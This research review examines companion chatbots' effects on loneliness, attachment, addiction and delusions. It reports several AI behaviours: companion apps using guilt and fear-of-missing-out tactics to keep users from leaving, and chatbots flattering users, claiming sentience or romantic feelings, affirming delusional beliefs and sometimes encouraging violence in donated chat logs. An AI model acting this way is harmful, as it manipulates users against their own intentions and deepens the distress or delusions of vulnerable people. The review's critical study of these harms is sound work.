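Commercial companion apps have no fixed end to a session. To find out what happens when someone tries to leave, De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. In 1,200 conversations across the apps, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye.

In 37% of farewells, the companion replied with what the researchers class as emotional manipulation. They found six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?") and the fear of missing out, as when a companion mentions a selfie it has taken and offers to show it. Some companions wrote as if they were physically holding the user back. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but the users' goodbyes were simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

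The researchers found that users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of the conversations in three collections of real chats. The share rose above half in some of the longest conversations, so the tactics are most likely to reach the people who use a companion most.

In experiments with 3,300 American adults, chatbots' manipulative farewells increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiplier is so large partly because people usually do very little after saying goodbye. Participants stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. For example, someone might stay to see a selfie the chatbot mentioned, or to object to being guilt-tripped.

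People carried on chatting without enjoying it more, which resembles the split between wanting and liking. But a craving draws people back, whereas these tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app and criticise it to others. De Freitas and colleagues accept that the apps may not rely on traditional mechanisms of addiction, such as dopamine-driven rewards, but argue that the tactics can have a similar result because people stay longer than they intended. This is a good reason to object to the tactics, even if it falls well short of addiction.

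Saying goodbye to a colder chatbot isn't necessarily easier. Among people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who chose to say goodbye, 15.8% of those with the coldest chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% of those with the other versions.

### When a companion changes

Companies sometimes end or alter a user's relationship with a chatbot. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

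De Freitas and another team compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard Gazette). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in ChatGPT communities. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

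Of the posts about losing an attachment, roughly 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are percentages of those posts, not of all users, and De Freitas points out that the words are not clinical assessments. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are also unlikely to be typical users, and an unpopular update gives unhappy users more reason to post.

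The timing of the changes makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary survey of unhappy users. Neither company changed its product because of how a particular user felt that week, so the sudden shift is good evidence that the updates upset people in these communities. It is less clear why the reaction was larger at Replika. Its focus on intimate relationships may explain the difference, but OpenAI had also announced its update in advance, which may have reduced the reaction there.

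Researchers disagree about whether to call such reactions withdrawal. The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes Replika users' grief, anger and distress as "withdrawal-like" and suggestive of behavioural addiction, even if clinicians could not diagnose one. Kelly and colleagues emphasise grief more, and compare the experience to having a therapist end treatment without preparing the client. They add that distress at losing a service may be expected, and may partly be a consumer protection issue. Some Replika users had paid for a feature that the company removed.

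Much of this distress seems better described as grief than as addiction. ChatGPT users could still chat for as long as they liked after the update, and Replika users could still talk to their companions, but both groups had lost a particular character. A smoker whose usual brand disappears can get nicotine from another, whereas someone whose friend has changed is not much comforted by the availability of other people. This doesn't rule out addiction in some users, but the posts alone are poor evidence for it.

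Grief also does not show that the attachment was bad for people. De Freitas told the Gazette that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can offer security and support. He thinks the main danger is that a company's decisions can hurt people who have come to rely on its product.

### The coregulation hypothesis

Maurich Novelli and colleagues offer a different explanation for why people might find it hard to go back to human company, which they call asymmetric coregulation. They hypothesize that someone who gets used to an undemanding chatbot then finds being with people harder. Their hypothesis builds on social baseline theory, which holds that the human brain evolved to work in the presence of others and treats company as its normal condition. When other people are nearby, threats seem smaller and tasks feel easier.

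The chatbot affects the user's emotional state through validation, pacing and refusal, but the user can only steer its next replies.

The 2026 JMIR Mental Health paper leaves the hypothesis for future work to test. The evidence it describes as consistent with the hypothesis is the grief over Replika and GPT-4o. This evidence is weak because anyone attached to a companion would be upset to lose it. Grief doesn't show that the person's nervous system had changed, or that talking to a friend had become harder.

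A good test would measure how demanding people find human company before and after a long period of chatbot use, ideally with random assignment and some measure of bodily stress. Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest, and participants with friendly chatbots were no more or less socially connected after a month than those with cold ones. But they used the chatbots for only five to ten minutes a day, which is probably too little to change anyone's expectations of other people. The hypothesis could still be right for someone who spends every evening with a companion chatbot, and the opposite could also be true for a shy person who uses one to practise.

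### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Treuer and Incze argue for treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction. People can become addicted without taking a drug, as happens with gambling. Chatbots have several of the qualities that make other online activities hard to resist, including constant availability and instant, personal feedback. They also offer validation without the friction of a human relationship. An addiction framework would also prompt clinicians to ask about hours of use, lost sleep and neglected relationships, which they might otherwise overlook.

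Treuer and Incze accept that loneliness or the early stages of psychosis may lead people to chatbots, in which case heavy use would be a symptom rather than a cause. They support their argument with a widely used model of internet addictions, in which personality, mood, habits of thought and self-control interact. That model is broad enough to fit almost any absorbing online activity, so its fit with chatbots doesn't tell us much.

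Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) dispute the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. The article appeared in *Addictive Behaviors*, a specialist journal, so the scepticism comes from within addiction research. The review of 12 studies that Dolan described was also sceptical.

Larger reviews suggest that much of the problem lies in how researchers have studied the question. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 studies of "problematic AI use". Almost all relied on surveys, most conducted at a single point in time, and 20 used college or university students. Some researchers treated dependence and addiction as the same thing, and others defined dependence as relying on AI for academic work. One study presented as research on reliance was actually about emotional bonds.

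This confusion makes survey figures hard to interpret. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. That could mean a major public health problem, or it could mean that many people would be mildly inconvenienced if ChatGPT went offline. A student who can't write an essay without a chatbot and a widower who can't sleep without saying goodnight to one need different kinds of help, even if they get the same score.

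The quality of the evidence is also modest. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) graded 22 empirical studies of engagement with AI and dependence on it, and judged that 16 provided weaker evidence, six moderate, and none higher. Yan selected and graded the studies alone and does not present the review as reproducible, so the exact numbers matter less than the overall assessment, which agrees with that of Dagnino and colleagues.

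When Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies by what they actually measured, compulsive use and emotional dependence looked somewhat different. Both were linked to loneliness, but compulsive use was also linked to escapism and low self-esteem, and was more common among younger people and men. Emotional dependence was linked to anxious attachment and to seeing the AI as warm and human. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants tended to be more emotionally dependent. These are all correlations from different groups, but they give some reason to suspect that the two are separate problems that sometimes occur together.

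Fang and colleagues cite research in which dependent Replika users saw the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. This sense of responsibility has no obvious counterpart in gambling or smoking. Someone who keeps returning out of guilt or duty may need to hear that the chatbot won't suffer, and advice about resisting cravings wouldn't address their reason for returning.

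On current evidence, "emotional dependence" fairly describes what some users experience, but "addiction" is still a hypothesis. Separation distress is well documented, and a randomised trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can increase it. Users have described relapse and use that interferes with their lives, though mostly in posts that no clinician checked. There is hardly any evidence of tolerance beyond reports of users spending more and more hours with chatbots. Researchers still need a study that follows heavy users over time and uses clinical interviews to establish how many of them have several of these problems at once and can't stop.

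The October 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests a more useful way to assess someone in the meantime. It separates the strength of an attachment from the person's ability to pause or adjust their use, and from any lasting distress or damage to sleep, responsibilities and relationships. One person may love a companion's familiar voice, grieve when it changes and still get on with daily life. Another who is equally attached may keep chatting at the expense of things that matter to them, and only that person would have a problem that resembles addiction. The editorial presents this approach as a proposal that researchers have yet to validate. It also warns against blaming the attachment for distress that may come from stigma, earlier symptoms or the loss of practical help.

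## Effects on loneliness and well-being

The JMIR paper relies on a Character.AI survey by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) for evidence on whether attachment to a chatbot leaves people lonelier or unhappier. They later revised the survey paper as *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026.

The 1,131 participants were American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. They answered six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging, and the researchers averaged the answers into a well-being score. Participants also picked one main reason for using the chatbots: companionship, entertainment, productivity or curiosity. A subset of 237 shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages, for an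 extra $20.

People who picked companionship as their reason for using the chatbot had lower well-being than equally intensive users who picked other reasons (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The researchers label their coefficients as standardised, but the model's intercept of 4.57 makes sense only if the well-being score kept its original units. The gap therefore seems to be about half a point on a scale where the typical participant scored between 4 and 5.

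Only 11.8% of participants picked companionship, so the comparison depends on about 133 people. But when participants described the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Companionship was also associated with lower well-being when researchers measured companionship from these descriptions (−0.32) or from the chat histories (−0.27).

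Some of this companionship may be fictional roleplay. People used Character.AI to play characters such as princes and wizards, and 68.0% of the donated sessions included romantic or intimate roleplay. Software that sorts conversations by topic may not reliably distinguish someone who is in love with a chatbot from someone who is writing a love story with it.

### Heavy use and disclosure

Heavier use overall was associated with higher well-being (0.27), but the measure of use was mostly about attitudes. Two of its seven questions covered time spent each day and the number of chatbots. The other five covered attitudes, including whether people were proud to tell others about their chatbots. A cheerful person who was enthusiastic about chatbots would score highly, so the result doesn't show that people who spend more time with them are happier. The association also disappeared among the people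 who donated their chats.

The gap between companionship users and everyone else was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or were more willing to disclose personal matters. Adding up the coefficients shows how well-being changed within each group, for an increase of one standard deviation:

| Increase in | Companionship users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
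| Willingness to disclose | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Companionship users who chatted intensively were about as happy as those who chatted less. The gap between companionship users and the other group widened with intensity because intensive users in the other group were happier. Disclosure is more worrying, since companionship users who disclosed more reported lower well-being. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions, so both need some caution.

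The size of the main gap also depends on what the researchers hold constant. When they adjusted for the size of people's social networks instead of their intensity of use, the gap shrank from −0.48 to −0.22, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Well-being was 0.49 higher for each standard deviation increase in the size of people's networks of close friends and relatives.

### The claim about small social networks

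Stanford HAI's announcement *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) linked intense use to poor well-being among people with small social networks, especially when they wanted companionship. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) also singled out people with limited networks. The figures in the Stanford team's May 2026 revision don't support this.

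People with fewer close friends and relatives had lower well-being and were more likely to pick companionship. But the well-being gap between companionship users and others was about the same whether their networks were large or small. The estimated difference in that gap was 0.07 (interval −0.14 to 0.28), which could easily be due to chance, and a statistical comparison favoured the model without a difference by about 6.5 to 1. The estimate is rough because so few people picked companionship.

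Contrary to the announcement, the link between intensity of use and higher well-being was stronger for people with smaller networks. For someone with an average network, well-being was 0.25 higher with each one-standard-deviation increase in intensity. The difference was 0.36 for someone with a network one standard deviation smaller and 0.14 for someone with a network one standard deviation larger. Among isolated people, heavy chatbot users were happier on average than light users.

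Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The same numbers also fit the idea that chatbots help most when people have few friends. A survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right.

### Which came first?

The same problem affects the main finding, since companionship users could score lower for well-being even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 300 are lonely and score 3.5 for well-being, while the other 700 score 5. If 24% of the lonely users and 7% of the others use the chatbot mainly for companionship, the companionship users will average 4.11 and everyone else 4.61. That half-point gap is about the same as in the real survey.

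If companionship users start out scoring 0.5 lower on well-being than everyone else, and the chatbot raises each of their scores by 0.2, they will still score 0.3 lower. In a one-time survey, a helpful chatbot can therefore look harmful if enough unhappy people turn to it.

Adjusting for loneliness wouldn't solve the problem, because loneliness is part of the well-being score. Solving it would require knowing how lonely people were before they started using the chatbot. There is good reason to suspect that unhappy people seek companionship, since people with small networks chose it more often. Of the conversations with a high level of disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress. Someone who is grieving or frightened has more distress to disclose, so lower well-being could just as easily lead to disclosure as result from it.

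None of this shows that the chatbots are harmless. People could turn to a chatbot because they are lonely and then become lonelier from using it, which is the loop Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe. Testing for it requires surveying the same people more than once.

### Following users for a year

For *Living with AI Companions*, the Stanford team and two additional researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, once the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. The coefficient was −0.03 and could easily be due to chance.

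The researchers found two indirect links between chatbot use and lower well-being. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and this later use was associated with lower well-being. Heavy users at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being too. Both links were tiny. For each, an increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with a drop of 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations in well-being.

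The subtitle uses the word "predicts", but the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so the order of events is unknown for the most important links. Someone who became depressed during the year might go out less and use chatbots more as a result. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the recruitment site, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

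*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) gives clearer evidence on timing because it surveyed people repeatedly. It followed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, surveying them up to four times over a year. Between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots for social purposes at any one time, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). These purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so the group was broader than people who treat a chatbot as a friend.

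People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. One would expect this pattern if isolation and chatbot use reinforced each other. However, the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected.

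Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatbot use is less likely to change it. That is plausible, but a result from a single question is also more likely to be a fluke, and the researchers urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than the evidence for the reverse, because it appeared with both measures.

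A longer study, led by Aalto University in Finland, covered two years. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* similarly reports a concern that companions comfort people at first but can later draw them away from important relationships.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

Experiments address reverse causation by randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot or do something else. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned online workers to different 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

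| Activity | Participants | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

A fifth group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person, though most of them saw through it.

Talking to the AI companion and talking to a person each lowered loneliness by about seven points. Loneliness fell by about three points among people who watched YouTube, which may have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that the companion worked better than YouTube, but the evidence is weak because the groups were small and the difference was less than four points. The companion clearly worked better than doing nothing, but that comparison is an easy one because sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone made people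 lonelier.

In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats with a companion based on GPT-4. On average, their loneliness was 5.9 points lower after a chat than before it. It was also lower than in a control group who only answered the loneliness questions, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days.

People got some relief from loneliness after each conversation with the companion, but there is no sign that they started the next day less lonely because of it. After-chat loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day over the week, while loneliness in the control group, which used no chatbot, fell by 1.4 points a day. The researchers think that taking part in a daily study probably explains the gradual decline in both groups. The abstract's statement that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week" could therefore be misread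 as describing a lasting improvement.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested what makes a chatbot relieve loneliness. They gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4 with different instructions. A caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that avoided emotional language lowered it by 2.1 points. A chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no real difference. People felt far more heard by the companion (an average score of 71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25).

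This complicates the JMIR paper's case against simulated empathy. The caring language that worries Maurich Novelli and colleagues also seems to be what makes people feel less lonely. A company that removed all warmth from its chatbot would probably remove most of this benefit too.

### Two or three weeks later

Longer trials have been less encouraging. Li, in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, one group exchanged daily texts with another randomly chosen student, a second talked to an AI designed to be a supportive friend, and a third wrote a sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

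Texting a person had a modest benefit of around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. New students may also be unusually likely to benefit, because they live among hundreds of people who also want friends, and a text exchange could lead to meeting for coffee. The effect could differ for a housebound person of 80.

Guingrich and Graziano compared three weeks with a companion chatbot to three weeks of word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot users did have a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots make people lose interest in human company, although people who want company don't necessarily find it. The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues can't show whether using a chatbot affects loneliness,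 because every participant used one.

### Chatbots built for mental health

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot that isn't sold as a friend. Researchers trained it on material based on established psychotherapy, including cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list.

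Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that users improved more than people on the waiting list in all three areas.

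Those percentages compare Therabot users with themselves at the start of the trial, so they overstate what the chatbot caused. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have improved anyway. The comparison with the waiting list is the proper test, but it can't separate the effect of the therapy from that of regular attention, because people on the waiting list received neither.

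The trial by Heinz and colleagues provides much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied users, and its participants had serious symptoms. But it provides little evidence about ordinary companion apps. The researchers write that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". They also warn that generative AI can become dangerous for people in crisis without clinical oversight like the trial's.

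University of Sussex researchers analysed feedback from 4,000 users of Wysa, a commercial mental health app, and concluded that people benefit when they develop emotional intimacy with the chatbot (Welstead, 2025, *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close*). Users disclosed something personal, felt grateful and safe from judgement, and then described changes such as greater self-confidence or more energy. Disclosure and benefit encouraged each other, and many users came to call the app a friend, companion or therapist.

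This is nearly the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result, in which companionship users who disclosed more had lower well-being. But reverse causation could explain both results. People may grow close to Wysa because it has already helped them, and people may confide in Character.AI because they are already unhappy. The Sussex study also had no comparison group, and people who quit the app early had little reason to write about emotional intimacy. Users' accounts show that many people value these chatbots, and some credit one with halting suicidal thoughts, but these accounts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

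The Sussex study reported benefits, but one of its researchers, Runyu Shi, warned that people who form intimate bonds with chatbots could get stuck in a "self-fulfilling loop" in which dangerous perceptions go unchallenged. This is very close to the concern in the JMIR paper.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues measured it within minutes of a conversation, while Li looked for a change over two weeks. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely right after a conversation without making them less lonely over two weeks. Hermann, a marketing professor whom Schoenberger quotes, praised the De Freitas experiments as rigorous evidence of "momentary relief", which seems the right description.

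The results also depend on what chatbots are compared with. They did better than doing nothing or waiting for treatment, no better than journaling or word games over a few weeks, and worse than contact with a fellow student. The fairest comparison is with whatever a person would otherwise do. The United States has one mental health provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), so for many people the realistic alternative to a therapy chatbot is no therapy. Someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend could be worse off using the chatbot.

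The effects of product and purpose are harder to separate, because people choose different products for different reasons. Therabot delivers a treatment, and people use it for help with particular symptoms. A romantic character on Character.AI does not deliver treatment. But even a general chatbot can support human relationships if someone uses it that way. In another 2026 experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it.

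Researchers also use "well-being" to mean different things. A person may feel calmer and less depressed while seeing less of their friends, so a symptom questionnaire would show a benefit and a measure of social life would show harm. PsyPost's *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* describes experiments in which students expected an emotionally intelligent chatbot to improve their psychological well-being and reduce their social well-being. The headline's "destroy" is far too strong because the students were predicting how they would feel, but the JMIR paper's substitution hypothesis involves the same trade-off.

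The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier comes from surveys, and none of these randomised trials found that effect. But the trials lasted a month at most, and people usually chatted for only a few minutes a day, so they did not test the effects of spending every evening with a companion chatbot for a year. Researchers could hardly assign people to do that, but they could ask people who already do it to cut back for a few months and see whether they become less lonely than those who carry on. Severely lonely people would be the most important group to include, because Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help them.

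## Delusions and the term "AI psychosis"

Maurich Novelli and colleagues also worry that chatbots can worsen psychosis and mania. People use both terms loosely in everyday speech, so the clinical definitions come first.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, and some drugs can cause it. Its main signs are hallucinations, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking, and delusions. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture, which excludes ordinary religious faith. For example, a man who suspects his colleagues of leaving him out of lunch is not delusional if he drops the idea on finding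 their invitation in his spam folder. If he decides that they planted it there afterwards, his belief may be a delusion.

Mania is a disturbance of mood and energy. For a week or more, a person may be elated or irritable, hardly sleep, talk too fast to interrupt and start one grand project after another. Some people with mania also develop delusions, often about their own importance, but many do not.

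### What the term covers

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that conversations with chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, as *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, recounts. Press reports of such cases multiplied in 2025, and "AI psychosis" became the usual name for them. Joshua Au Yeung, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues compared the reported cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis in *An Echo Chamber of One*:

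| Symptom | In established psychotic illness | In reported chatbot cases |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Fixed beliefs that survive contrary evidence | The most common feature, often about the AI's sentience, special knowledge or love for the user |
| Hallucinations | Perceptions without an outside stimulus | Rare |
| Disorganised thinking | Speech that loses its thread | Not prominent, though some users write long, rambling texts with the chatbot |
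| Negative symptoms | Loss of emotion, motivation and sociability | Withdrawal from people, alongside intense engagement with the chatbot |
| Loss of control | A sense that an outside force controls one's thoughts or body | Willingly handing decisions to the chatbot |

The right-hand column comes from press stories and case reports, and the researchers don't offer it as diagnostic criteria. Some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" because most of these people have delusions but few other psychotic symptoms.

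Others see a closer resemblance to schizophrenia. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, point to bizarre beliefs, dramatic changes in behaviour and possible negative symptoms such as social withdrawal. But someone who stops seeing friends to talk to a chatbot all night hasn't, in their own view, lost interest in company.

### Whether it should be a diagnosis

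Neither manual lists AI psychosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term "strictly as a descriptive and heuristic label" in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues give arguments for and against making the term more than a label.

A recognised diagnosis would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, much as the recognition of gaming disorder drew attention to gaming. It would also give researchers a single definition for counting cases, and regulators could log cases as they log the side effects of medicines. People have long had delusions about technology, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* mentions a classic 1919 account of an "influencing machine" with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. The chatbot cases are new because a chatbot can reply and extend the delusion, including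 with details the patient hadn't thought of.

The main objection to the term is that it implies a cause that nobody has established. Existing diagnoses may also be enough. A psychiatrist can diagnose a brief psychotic episode or a relapse of schizophrenia and record heavy chatbot use as a contributing factor, as they would a bereavement. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* presents the cases as a familiar illness in a modern form, made more dangerous because a chatbot can easily join in the delusion.

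The label also carries stigma, and people already stretch it to cover mania without psychosis or intense attachment to a chatbot. Someone who has read about AI psychosis may interpret their own experience in those terms and describe it that way to a doctor, which would make the cases look more alike than they are.

A separate diagnosis seems premature. Most of the practical benefits don't require one, since psychiatrists can already ask patients about chatbot use, and researchers can agree on a definition for counting cases without declaring a new illness.

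### Starting, worsening or supplying the content

Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital convinced that ChatGPT is an angel with a message for her. If she would have stayed well without the chatbot, it started her illness. If she would have fallen ill anyway but less severely, it made the illness worse. If she would have been just as ill but believed the angel was speaking through her television, the chatbot only supplied the content of the delusion. A safer chatbot would have spared her the whole illness in the first case, part of it in the second and none of it in the third.

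Clinicians can't know what would have happened to a patient without the chatbot, so they have to judge from clues, such as whether the symptoms came before the heavy use. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, psychosis often begins when an event such as a break-up or first use of a strong drug affects someone who is already vulnerable. Even if a chatbot triggered the episode, something else might have done so a year later.

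Tong and colleagues also describe people who never become psychotic. These people have what psychiatrists call an overvalued idea, a strong preoccupation that falls short of a delusion, and a flattering chatbot reinforces it. Tong and colleagues think the existing reports aren't enough to distinguish these kinds of case reliably.

### Case reports

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises one of the most detailed cases, that of a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychotic illness. After long conversations with a chatbot, she believed that she could communicate with her dead brother. She was agitated, with racing thoughts and rapid speech. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. But she had also been losing sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant for attention-deficit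 hyperactivity disorder, and either could have contributed to her condition.

Other reports also involve drugs. Caldwell and Ho's *Machine madness* (2025) describes AI psychosis occurring together with substance-induced psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting influences but not the primary cause.

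Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report another case, a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. After six weeks of antipsychotic medication he had improved only a little, and he had gone from a few hours of gaming and social media to most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis came first, so the chatbot can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep it going. He may also have withdrawn to his room because the treatment wasn't working.

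The press cases include some people with no known psychiatric history. One man in Ontario turned to ChatGPT for help with his son's school assignment and within three weeks was convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He stopped sleeping properly and became paranoid. This is about as close as the published accounts come to a chatbot starting an illness, but a person with no diagnosis may still have been vulnerable.

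These reports make it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but counting them requires care. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a July 2026 review, includes a table of numbered "cases", but case 21 is an expert commentary and case 22 is a review of other research.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

A clinician usually learns what a chatbot wrote from the patient's memory of it. Jared Moore and colleagues could read the words themselves, because 19 users or their families donated the logs that Mehta's team later used to estimate who influenced whom. There were 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers first identified the broad themes in each person's log:

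| Theme | Users, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| A new pseudoscientific theory, such as faster-than-light travel | 9 |
| Discussion of whether AI is sentient | 9 |
| Rituals, in words or actions | 6 |
| Having supernatural powers | 4 |
| Being watched | 3 |
| A need to tell the authorities or the media about a discovery | 2 |

They then had a language model label every message using a list of 28 behaviours. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Such claims appeared in 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages.

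The paper gives the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because the category includes summarising what the user said to show understanding, which good therapists also do. The 37.5% figure is a better guide to what went wrong.

Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after other messages. Moore's team suggests that romance may promote heavy use or result from it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to express it in return and to claim sentience in its next few messages.

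The researchers manually confirmed 82 messages in which users wrote about hurting others. They report that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in a third of cases, although one passage gives 17%. The higher figure is probably right, because it appears twice and the 17% may be a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, and they had no diagnoses of the users. In an interview for *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Moore said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. It is safer to claim that chatbots play a role in these spirals than that they encourage them.

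### Hospital records

Psychiatrists report seeing different numbers of such patients. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis, but it never came, according to Harvard University (2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, as Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports. To move beyond such impressions, two groups have searched medical records.

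Østergaard's group searched the notes of psychiatric patients in central Denmark for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients, and two assessors agreed that chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 of them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched Vanderbilt's records but kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They counted a case as AI psychosis if the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse.

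| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients receiving mental health care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Cases | 38, of which 11 mainly involved delusions | 28 |
| Share of patients | 0.07%, or 0.02% for delusions | 0.013% |

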